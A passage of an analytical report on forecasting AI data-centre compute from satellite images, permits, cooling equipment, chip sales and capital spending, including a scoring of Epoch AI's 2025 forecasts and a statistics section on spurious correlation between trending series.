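The European satellite Sentinel-2 photographs most places every few days, and its images are free. Each pixel is ten metres across, which is enough to see when a developer clears land or puts a roof on a large building. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which are taken much less often. Epoch AI's record of Abilene, for example, uses five such images, the latest from July 2026.

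Satellite images are useful for checking developers' announcements. FAS compared the two for a data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first said the data centre would open in the third quarter of 2025, but later said the initial phase would open in December 2026.

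It is harder to tell when the chips start running. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof goes on, but it allows longer if the cooling or power equipment is missing. The table compares that assumption with five buildings for which Epoch AI dated the roof and later estimated the start from other evidence.

| Building | Roof seen complete | Estimated start | Days between |
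|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, building 4 | 13 February 2026 | 14 June 2026 | 121 |
| New Carlisle, building 16 | 26 September 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 178 |
| New Carlisle, building 11 | 10 May 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 227 |
| Abilene, building 4 | 26 September 2025 | 23 May 2026 | 239 |
| Prometheus, building 18 | 14 October 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 412 |

Four of the five buildings took longer than 150 days. The true intervals may be even longer, because a roof can be finished weeks before a satellite photographs it. The Atlanta roof was almost complete in October 2025, so that building may have taken up to eight months. The start dates are also estimates, and five buildings are too few to give a new average. But the five cases suggest that 150 days is optimistic for the largest campuses.

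Small clues help to narrow down when a building started running. In March 2026, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked finished, but Epoch AI noticed fewer cars parked beside them than beside the first two and did not count those buildings as running.

Heat is better evidence that a building is operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 showing bright roof vents on four of six buildings. About 69 percent of the neighbouring gas plant's capacity was also running, close to the 67 percent expected if four of the six buildings were operating.

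Estimates can also reach the public late. On 10 September 2026 Oracle confirmed that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's database raised its figure for the site from 421 to 618 megawatts on 28 October, according to its change log, *AI data centers updates*. The database now dates the increase to 10 September, but anyone who checked it in early October would have seen 421 megawatts.

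### What permits add

Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application lists the generators, so an analyst can calculate:

backup capacity = number of generators × capacity of each generator

A hypothetical air permit application for 60 backup generators of 3 megawatts each would indicate 180 megawatts of backup capacity. Developers often buy enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the total is also an estimate of facility power. But some buy much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Gas turbines need an air permit too, and the application often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

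Permits are most useful for buildings that don't exist yet. In May 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle campus had only foundations for buildings 19 to 32. An air permit filed that month gave their power capacity, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that they will start operating in March 2028. The date is based on the 22 months that the first sixteen buildings took from a similar stage.

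Permits give planned dates, and some prove more accurate than others. A Texas filing gave 24 December 2025 as the completion date for the data halls in Abilene's second building, and an image taken three weeks later showed a finished building. Another filing listed the fourth building as due by March 2026, about two months before it is thought to have started.

Equipment on site can also differ from the permit. According to FAS, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. An analyst who relied on the permits would have underestimated the site's power supply by more than half.

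### From cooling equipment to IT power

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives an estimate of its IT power. Epoch AI measures the units in high-resolution images and estimates each one's capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. It derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates:

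IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, instead of its usual 1.4.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which can be converted using industry rules of thumb. Three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

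144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, but their agreement confirms only the capacity of the towers, which may be larger than the computers need. Epoch AI put the IT power of the whole Omaha site at 158 megawatts in October 2025, less than the cooling capacity of that one building. If the building was already running, the towers had a lot of spare capacity, and the formula alone would have overestimated the building's IT power.

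Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80 percent of cases, which for an estimate of 500 megawatts means between 357 and 700. Product specifications allow for larger errors, because the same cooling unit can remove up to twice or half as much heat depending on how its operator runs it. Epoch AI compared the cooling model's results with other estimates where it had them, such as those based on chip counts, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those estimates. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI had used the same reference data to tune it.

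SpaceX's stock-market filing describes expansions that would bring its Colossus 2 site to at least 830 megawatts of server power, or about 946 megawatts of IT power including networking. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that in June 2026 the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900. The cooling estimate is 10 percent below the 946-megawatt figure from the filing. This is encouraging, although the analysts had read the filing before they made the comparison.

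Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which had the most IT power of any known AI site in the spring of 2026, uses these buildings.

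### How long large sites take to build

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of facility power at between 1 and 3.6 years for the sites it tracked. None had yet reached 1 gigawatt, so the range depended on projected dates. Three have probably reached it since: Colossus 2 about 1.3 years after land clearing began, New Carlisle after 2.1 years and Abilene after 2.4. Meta began clearing land for Prometheus in April 2022 and will probably need about five years to reach 1 gigawatt, well outside the original range.

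Construction has become faster. SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of building sites, examined 138 projects due to open in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 gigawatts, in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). The median building time was five months shorter than in its earlier data, and large campuses were often built as quickly as smaller ones. This does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's argument that lead times grow with scale, which concerns future projects many times larger. SynMax's finding applies only to projects that break ground.

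Faster building doesn't help if the power arrives late, so for sites that generate their own power, the power plant's completion date can be a better guide to when they will start running than the date the roof goes on. Meta has put some of its chips in large weatherproof tents, and at one of its projects the first structures went up eight weeks after land clearing began. At Prometheus, most of the last six tents had roofs by May 2026. Under the 150-day rule, they would start running in October 2026, but Epoch AI does not expect them to run until July 2028, when a new gas plant should be ready.

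### Scoring the November 2025 forecast

When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it gave the month in 2026 when each of five sites would probably reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. The table compares those dates with its current estimates. The database gives IT power, so we multiplied it by 1.2 and by 1.4 to get a range for facility power. For example, Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power become about 990 to 1,150 megawatts of facility power.

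| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power and date | Facility power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW, 23 March | 1,090–1,270 MW | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW, 15 June | 1,140–1,320 MW | About four months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 MW, 14 June | 760–890 MW | Not reached, no increase projected |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW, 30 November | 810–950 MW | Not reached, expected in 2027 |
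| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW, 1 November | 990–1,150 MW | About four months late |

Three of the five sites reached 1 gigawatt in 2026, all later than projected, and the other two did not. Random errors would probably have made some sites early. A forecaster using similar projections should therefore expect delays and could reasonably add a few months to each date.

The two misses have different causes. Epoch AI overestimated the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta, which it then called Microsoft Fayetteville. All four buildings are running but together fall short of 1 gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. The shortfall of 11 to 24 percent is within the usual error of Epoch AI's power estimates, and Epoch AI had described the site as borderline in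 its forecast.

Part of the change in Prometheus's figures came from reclassifying buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 an industry expert told the team that six buildings it had counted as AI buildings were not. Removing them lowered the site's planned compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Power and construction delays account for at least some of the rest of the change, since several finished tents had to wait for their gas plants.

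Epoch AI expected Abilene's last two buildings to start in July until Oracle's April post showed that only 200 megawatts were operational. It then moved the date straight to November. The new date may have been accurate, but Epoch AI inferred it from the pace of earlier buildings, and Oracle had confirmed only six buildings by September. If the true ratio of facility power to IT power is as low as 1.2, the site's facility power is about 11 megawatts short of 1 gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1,176 megawatts.

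All of these results come from the organisation that made the forecast, which also decides when each building counts as running. Outside evidence is good for the first six buildings at Abilene and fairly good for Colossus 2. It is weaker for New Carlisle, where Epoch AI inferred the March date from how long earlier buildings had taken.

The forecast was more accurate for the five sites combined. It implied that they would have at least 5 gigawatts of facility power by July 2026. They had about 3.9 to 4.6 gigawatts at the end of that month, but passed 5 gigawatts by the end of November, when Epoch AI estimated their combined IT power at 4.419 gigawatts. By then Colossus 2 had grown to 1.246 gigawatts, which helped make up for the two sites that fell short.

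Epoch AI's forecast for the largest site was also close. It had predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and its late-November estimate was 1.475 million. These data would therefore have been a good basis for forecasting the largest site at the end of the year, even though the forecast date for that site's first gigawatt was wrong by four months.

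Later projections have also changed. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete in September 2027, but it now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028.

### How a total can be right when half its parts are wrong

SynMax has tested a much larger set of dates. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* starts from a list of 168 projects that the data company IIR Energy, its partner, expected by the end of June 2026. The list dates from 8 September 2025 and adds up to 11 gigawatts. Only 5.5 gigawatts of it arrived on time. But about 10 gigawatts came online in all, because projects added to the database after September contributed another 5.3. (The two parts add up to 10.8, and SynMax does not explain the difference.)

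The error in a total depends on how far the mistakes cancel out:

error in total = capacity listed that did not arrive − capacity that arrived without being listed

The list overstated the total by 5.5 − 5.3 = 0.2 gigawatts, or by 1 gigawatt if we use SynMax's rounded total. That is an error of at most 10 percent, even though half of the listed capacity was late. The error was small because unlisted projects made up for most of the late capacity, which may not happen again. If only 2 gigawatts of unlisted projects had arrived, the total would have been 7.5 gigawatts and the list would have been 47 percent too high.

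The unlisted projects were probably not unusually fast. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and the deadline came less than ten months after the list, so most of the 5.3 gigawatts must already have been under construction in September 2025. IIR Energy had not yet recorded that capacity. Better coverage would therefore have improved the list more than better estimates of building speed.

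For frontier AI compute, each company's capacity matters as well as the total. If a site for OpenAI opens a year late and one for Meta opens unexpectedly, the world's capacity may be close to the forecast while the forecasts for both companies are wrong. SynMax's figures also cover all kinds of data centres and record when construction finished, which may be before the chips start running.

SynMax was testing its own product, a service that gives each project an earliest, a median and a latest date. Its best result concerns 12 projects whose reported dates were earlier than SynMax's earliest possible date. Eleven were late, and the exception was a small 30-megawatt site. If half of all projects were late, independently of each other, a random group of 12 would include at least 11 late projects only about 0.3 percent of the time. The method therefore seems able to identify reported dates that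 are too early.

The evidence for the median dates is less clear. SynMax describes their accuracy as close to 50 percent, which is what a true median should give, but its table shows 66 percent of projects and 69 percent of capacity. The company also reports results for only one starting date, which it chose itself. Results for several starting dates, scored by someone else, would be more convincing.

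### The 2026 dispute over delays

In early 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate was tracking 777 large data centres announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026, but Sightline Climate (2026) expected 30 to 50 percent of that capacity to miss the end of the year. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), only 5 gigawatts were under construction and up to 11 gigawatts had no sign of construction, although such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

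Of 110 projects in Sightline's records that were due in 2025, 26 percent were late and 10 percent had quietly changed their dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). If those are separate groups, 36 percent slipped in 2025, so a forecast of 30 to 50 percent for 2026 implies about the same rate or a somewhat worse one. Delays were most common among smaller and newer developers, a Sightline analyst told Latitude Media (2026).

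Sightline still expected a record year. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts is late, between 8 and 11 gigawatts would still arrive on time, compared with nearly 6 in 2025. Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects. But by April some news outlets were reporting that half of the year's American data centres faced delay or cancellation.

In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival dataset, objected in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) that the count was full of speculative projects that no careful analyst would have expected in 2026. One developer had announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress. Another site was planned for 1.2 gigawatts, with only 50 megawatts promised for 2026, but some public estimates counted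 the full amount in that year.

SemiAnalysis also thought Sightline had missed a lot of construction. By its count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves in the United States. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 percent for sites that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for leased sites.

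The criticism of the count is persuasive, because the percentage of capacity that is late depends heavily on which projects an analyst includes in the plan. SynMax found nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 gigawatts, whose developers initially said they would open in 2026. In April it considered about 10 gigawatts likely to open that year. The table shows what share of each plan would be late if exactly 10 gigawatts opened. It is only an illustration, because the three plans cover different regions and project sizes.

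| Planned capacity for 2026 | Gigawatts | Share late if 10 GW arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, United States, as SemiAnalysis reports it | 12 | 17% |
| Sightline, worldwide | 16 | 38% |
| First claims recorded by SynMax | Over 30 | At least 67% |

The argument from stable forecasts is weaker, because a forecast that is 20 percent too high all year is just as stable. SemiAnalysis also claims success for its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, but the year was only half over and the number matched CoreWeave's own guidance.

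Some later reports add little. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) described a report by the firm Currence, but its figures are the same as Sightline's (777 projects, 16 gigawatts and 30 to 50 percent), so it should not count as a second source. In September, Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50 to 60 percent of planned data-centre capacity would come online, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). That is close to Sightline's view, but it is also a forecast rather than a count of what opened.

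The year has not ended, but the evidence so far suggests that Sightline was probably closer on how many announced projects would be late. Half of the capacity on the list that SynMax tested, which covers the first six months of 2026, missed its date. SemiAnalysis was probably closer on total capacity, since about 10 gigawatts came online by June despite the delays, and construction spending nearly doubled in the year to October.

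The five sites in Epoch AI's forecast help explain how both can be true. They belong to large, well-funded projects, and all fell behind the forecast. But a site delayed by two to four months usually still opens in the same calendar year, so a year-end count would miss most such delays. They would matter a great deal to someone forecasting which developer has the most compute in a given quarter.

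A campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI will provide a clearer test. In June 2026 Oracle expected to deliver it in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues read the federal filings for the gas pipeline the site depends on, found that regulators had opened a full review, and moved their estimated date for first power to 2029. In November Epoch AI still projected that the whole site, with 1,750 megawatts of IT power, would be complete in 2028.

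## Chip sales, capital spending and equipment orders

Chips are among the last inputs to reach a data centre, and servers cost more than the building that houses them. The companies that make and buy chips and servers publish accounts every quarter, and some Taiwanese suppliers report every month. The lead times in this table are rough estimates based on the order in which companies make and install the equipment.

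| Series | Published | Likely lead over running compute | What blurs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' data-centre revenue | Quarterly | Weeks to two quarters from the sale | Prices, new chip models |
| Chipmakers' purchase commitments | Quarterly | Months to years | Prices, length of contracts |
| Memory and advanced packaging sales | Mostly quarterly | One to three quarters | Prices, other buyers |
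| Taiwanese firms' sales | Monthly | Weeks to months | Other products, exchange rates |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | Quarterly | Weeks for servers, longer for buildings | Prices, leases |
| Capital spending guidance | Quarterly | Up to a year or more | Accounting changes, revised plans |
| Turbine and transformer orders | Mostly quarterly | Months to years | Other buyers, reservations |

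### Chip revenue and purchase commitments

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). A year later it was $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

Nvidia's sales figures give little warning of new computing capacity. Nvidia published its 2025 results 24 days after the quarter ended and its August 2026 results, in which it reported $89.0 billion (NVIDIA, 2026), after 31 days. The average sale happens about six weeks before the quarter ends, so it is roughly ten weeks old when outsiders learn of it. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers put its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month. Chips installed that quickly are already running when the revenue figure appears. If installation takes a full quarter, which is one of Epoch AI's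 assumptions, the figure gives about three weeks' notice.

Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, up 12 percent. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. The forecast excludes sales of data-centre chips to China.

Nvidia's purchase commitments, the amounts it has agreed to buy from its suppliers, give an indication of output even further ahead. They rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear contracts for memory. A company that replaces a one-year contract with a three-year one triples its commitments without buying any more each year, so Nvidia's output may not grow as much as its commitments have.

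The delivery dates can also mislead, because Nvidia has not yet placed all its orders for later periods. It expects to take $69 billion of these supplies in the quarter to January 2027 and $203 billion in the following fiscal year, or about $51 billion a quarter. The quarterly figure is 26 percent lower, even though Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75 percent that year. The commitments therefore set a rough minimum for future purchases, and only for as long as Nvidia and its suppliers keep to the contracts.

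### Memory, packaging and monthly sales from Taiwan

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory or packaging capacity can limit the number of finished chips, so growth in the output of both should come before growth in chip sales.

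The main memory makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, report sales every quarter, but prices can change faster than output. If memory revenue rises by 60 percent and prices rise by 40 percent, output has grown by only about 14 percent. Total output is also a poor guide to how much memory is made for AI, because a manufacturer can make more for AI by making less for personal computers. Higher memory and storage costs have already raised PC prices, which helped to cut Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licences by 22 percent in the quarter to September (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*).

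Taiwan's listed companies must publish each month's sales by about the tenth of the next month. They include TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, and server assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta. These sales reports are the most frequent figures in the supply chain, but TSMC's total includes phone chips and moves with the exchange rate. An assembler's sales can also jump without it building more servers, if it starts buying the chips itself instead of installing chips its customer bought. One month of high sales is therefore weak evidence of growth in AI compute, but several such months at both TSMC and the assemblers would be more convincing.

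### Separating price from quantity

Every series in the table is normally in money, so a forecaster has to remove the effect of prices:

growth in quantity = growth in spending ÷ growth in price

Nvidia has so far absorbed much of the rise in its component costs to honour existing orders, but it plans to charge more in its next fiscal year and has not said how much more. If prices rose by 10 percent, revenue growth of 75 percent would mean that the quantity sold grew by 59 percent. Compute could still grow faster than that, because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

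Cloud companies' forecasts of their own spending have the same problem. During 2026, Meta and Microsoft changed their forecasts for the calendar year as follows.

| Company | Date of forecast | Capital spending in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Before April | $115–135 billion | – |
| Meta | April | $125–145 billion | Mainly higher component prices |
| Meta | October | $135–145 billion | Raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion |
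| Microsoft | April | $190 billion | Included $25 billion for higher component prices |
| Microsoft | July | $175 billion | Accounting change for leases |
| Microsoft | October | About $170 billion | Followed late deliveries of outside capacity |

Meta (2026) also attributed a smaller part of its April increase to the cost of data centres for later years. Neither reason implies more compute in 2026, even though the middle of the forecast range rose by $10 billion. That $10 billion is small compared with the growth in Meta's spending. Gerut (2026) puts Meta's 2025 spending at $72.2 billion, so the October range in Meta (2026) is 1.9 to 2 times as much. Subtracting the $10 billion lowers that to between 1.7 and 1.9 times. The price effect could be larger than $10 billion, because Meta's earlier forecast may already have allowed for some price increases.

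Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Microsoft attributed $25 billion, or 13 percent, of its April forecast to higher prices, so the same equipment would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices.

Microsoft's quarterly results show how far capital spending and new capacity can diverge. In April, Microsoft (2026) reported capital spending of $31.9 billion over three months in which it added a gigawatt of capacity. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported adding another gigawatt but spending $41 billion, 29 percent more. Prices explain some of the difference. Microsoft also rounds its capacity figures and spends money in one quarter on capacity that opens in another.

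### How leases distort capital spending

Microsoft's July forecast for capital spending was $15 billion lower than its April one, although the company said its plans had not changed. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026) explains that Microsoft had extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. American accounting rules generally treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as ordinary rent, which is not included in capital spending.

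The further cut in October was about $5 billion, close to the shortfall in the quarter to September, when Microsoft spent $45.2 billion rather than the $50 billion it had predicted. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the quarter's figure reflected delays in capacity from other companies. A forecaster who compared only the headline numbers would have seen an 11 percent cut between April and October, but most of that cut was due to accounting and much of the rest was probably due to delays.

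The mix of spending is a better indicator of compute than the total. Processors and other short-lived equipment made up about two thirds of Microsoft's spending in the quarter to June and about three quarters in the next, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Spending on this equipment therefore rose by roughly 24 percent while the total rose by 10 percent. Higher memory and storage prices caused some of that increase, and some of the equipment was ordinary processors.

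Companies also define capital spending differently. When a data-centre lease counts as a purchase, Microsoft includes its full value in the quarter the lease begins, while Meta includes only its repayments as it makes them. A $10 billion lease could therefore add $10 billion to Microsoft's quarterly figure but a small fraction of that to Meta's.

Leases that have not begun may be an earlier indicator than either figure. Microsoft had $329.1 billion in such leases in July, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026). But that sum covers many years of payments, so it can't be compared directly with a year's capital spending.

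The largest cloud companies are also a shrinking part of the market. Their quarterly purchases from Nvidia grew by 71 percent in the year to October 2026, to $60.1 billion. Sales to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, grew by 195 percent, to $47.5 billion. An analyst who followed only the largest companies would have missed 44 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Frontier developers rent some of the missed compute from the smaller cloud companies.

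### Orders for turbines and transformers

Gas turbine makers such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy report their orders every quarter. Large turbines can take years to arrive, so an order could be an early sign of new power supply. But utilities buy the same turbines to serve homes and factories, and some customers reserve a place in the production schedule before they have a firm project. Transformer orders are even harder to interpret, because utilities also need transformers to replace old ones and to connect wind and solar farms. Orders for both are usually reported by value, so higher prices can look like more equipment.

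Small generators can arrive quickly, as they did at Colossus 1. According to Cleanview, the data centre started up four months after the first ones reached the site. Generators from a rental company's existing fleet would not appear in manufacturers' new orders. An order that names a site, such as Crusoe's order of ten turbines for Abilene, is therefore more useful for forecasting AI compute than a manufacturer's total orders.

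### When more buildings add nothing

New compute needs both chips and powered space, so whichever is scarcer limits how much can be added. This made-up example assumes that no chips or powered space are left over from earlier quarters, and its figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Case | Chips delivered | Powered space ready | New running compute | Left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are short | 500 | 700 | 500 | Space for 200 |
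| Same, with 30% more space | 500 | 910 | 500 | Space for 410 |
| Space is short | 900 | 700 | 700 | 200 of chips |
| Same, with 30% more chips | 1,170 | 700 | 700 | 470 of chips |
| Space is short, with 30% more space | 900 | 910 | 900 | Space for 10 |

Building 30 percent more data-centre space adds no compute when chips are short, but raises compute by 29 percent when space is short. Extra chips add nothing when space is short. In practice, unused chips or buildings carry over to the next quarter. A surplus of chips therefore lengthens the delay between chip sales and compute coming into operation, and a surplus of buildings lengthens the delay after construction.

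Shortages at individual companies may not show up in national totals. Suppose one company has 100 chips and space for 50, and another has 50 chips and space for 100. Together they have 150 chips and space for 150, but only 100 can run unless one rents space or chips from the other.

The rule is also too strict for power, because a company with a full site can still add compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

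### The test of Horinger

China has plentiful electricity but limited access to advanced chips, so the argument predicts that its data centres will have less compute than their buildings and power could support. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives it 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 at the time were 1,112,000 and 946 megawatts. The gap has two parts:

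compute ratio = power ratio × ratio of compute per megawatt

7% ≈ 18% × 41%

The weaker chips explain the 41 percent. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, which matches that figure. But Horinger's much lower power use accounts for more of the gap, and Horinger's size alone doesn't show whether Huawei lacked chips, money or a reason to build more.

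Evidence from the site itself is ambiguous. Four of its buildings have cooling for 286 megawatts, but Epoch AI expects them to hold only 216 megawatts of computers once all four are running. Epoch AI got the lower figure by assuming that 76 percent of the racks are in use, a rate reported for the wider Horinger area. The empty racks could be waiting for chips, though data centres can have empty racks for other reasons. One building looked structurally complete in February 2025, except for some cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not consider it operational until May 2026. Either a chip shortage or the missing towers could have caused that delay.

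Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia sells, with high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacle, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Building more power stations in China would not close the gap in memory.

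Chinese companies also use imported chips, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Counting these, the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimates that they have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents now and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. Horinger has less than 2 percent of the current total. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would run on American-designed chips. Export rules and access to foreign clouds are therefore probably better predictors of Chinese AI compute than electricity supply.

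By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower the 7 percent figure for Horinger to 5.5 percent. Epoch AI projects that a fourth building at Horinger will start running in December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028. The fifth would raise the site's power by 63 percent but its compute by only 36 percent, the opposite of the American pattern, in which compute grows faster than power.

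### What looks scarcest in late 2026

Outside China, chips look somewhat scarcer than data-centre space with power, and memory seems to be the scarcest component. Nvidia says demand exceeds its supply, and it has offered to help suppliers pay for new factories. Memory prices have risen enough to affect both cloud budgets and PC sales. Chips also seem to sit unused for less time after delivery. Microsoft cut the time between receiving a GPU and using it by nearly half in its largest regions over the year to June 2026. If powered space were the main shortage, that delay should have grown.

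The case is not conclusive, because Nvidia benefits when customers believe its chips are scarce, and customers may schedule deliveries for when a building is ready. Some companies are clearly short of space. Microsoft said in April that it would remain short of capacity through 2026, according to Futurum's *Microsoft Q3 FY 2026 Earnings Show Cloud Growth, With Capacity Still Tight* (2026). It was still waiting for outside capacity in October. At Prometheus, Meta has finished data-centre tents but is still waiting for a gas plant.

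If data-centre space became the main shortage, installation would take longer, chips would sit in storage and customers would postpone deliveries. Memory prices would probably ease while rents for working data centres stayed high.

If demand weakened, rents would fall as well. Hood has said that Microsoft would slow its server purchases if demand changed, so chip orders could drop within a few quarters while builders finished projects already under way. A shortage of funding could have a similar effect. Meta's capital spending exceeded its cash from operations by $2.1 billion in the quarter to September, but Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

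Prices help distinguish these cases. If Nvidia's sales slow while memory prices keep rising, the most likely cause is a component shortage, which will leave new buildings partly empty. If sales and memory prices fall together, the cause is more likely a lack of space or demand, and data-centre rents should show which.

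## Why rising series correlate even when they are unrelated

Spurious regression, the false fit between unrelated series that both rise, can come from two different mechanisms, and each needs its own remedy.

### Two fixed trends

Two made-up series, both in logarithms, run for 16 quarters. One grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI compute sold since 2022. The other grows 1.5-fold a year and could be the sales of a shoe brand. Each varies around its own trend line with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10 percent. This noise is independent from quarter to quarter and between the two series.

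R-squared is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with another can account for. To calculate it here, number the quarters from 1 to 16. The variance of time is then (16² − 1) ÷ 12 = 21.25, and the trend contributes:

variance from the trend = (growth per quarter)² × 21.25

| | 3.3-fold series | 1.5-fold series |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per quarter, in logs | ln 3.3 ÷ 4 = 0.298 | ln 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.101 |
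| Variance from the trend | 1.893 | 0.218 |
| Variance from the noise | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Trend's share of the total | 0.995 | 0.956 |

The two series have only the passage of time in common, so the expected R-squared between them is roughly the product of the shares of variance explained by their trends, 0.995 × 0.956 = 0.95. Subtracting each series' true trend line leaves only independent noise, with a true correlation of zero. In a real sample of 16 quarters, chance would still give the detrended series an average R-squared of about 0.07.

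A forecaster who relied on the 0.95 correlation would make bad predictions. In the regression, compute rises by about 2.8 percent for each 1 percent rise in shoe sales. If shoe sales came in about 10 percent above their trend, which is ordinary noise, the forecaster would raise the compute forecast by about a third, when it should not change at all.

More data would make the result look stronger. The t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is about 16 in this example, and analysts usually treat anything beyond 2 as significant. With 32 quarters of data, the t-statistic would be about 48.

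### Series that wander

A series can also rise for years without any fixed trend. Suppose that

this quarter's value = φ × last quarter's value + a new shock

where φ (phi) sets how long shocks last. If φ is 0.5, only 6 percent of a shock remains after a year. If φ is 0.9, 66 percent remains. In both cases the series keeps returning to its average, and statisticians call it stationary, meaning that its average, its spread and its dependence on its own past do not change over time.

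If φ is exactly 1, shocks never fade and the series has a unit root. The simplest example is a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus an independent shock. A random walk has no average to return to. Its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, so after 16 quarters that distance is four times the size of a single shock. Over a short sample, a random walk can easily move mostly in one direction, and two unrelated walks that both do this will be strongly correlated.

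### A century of nonsense correlations

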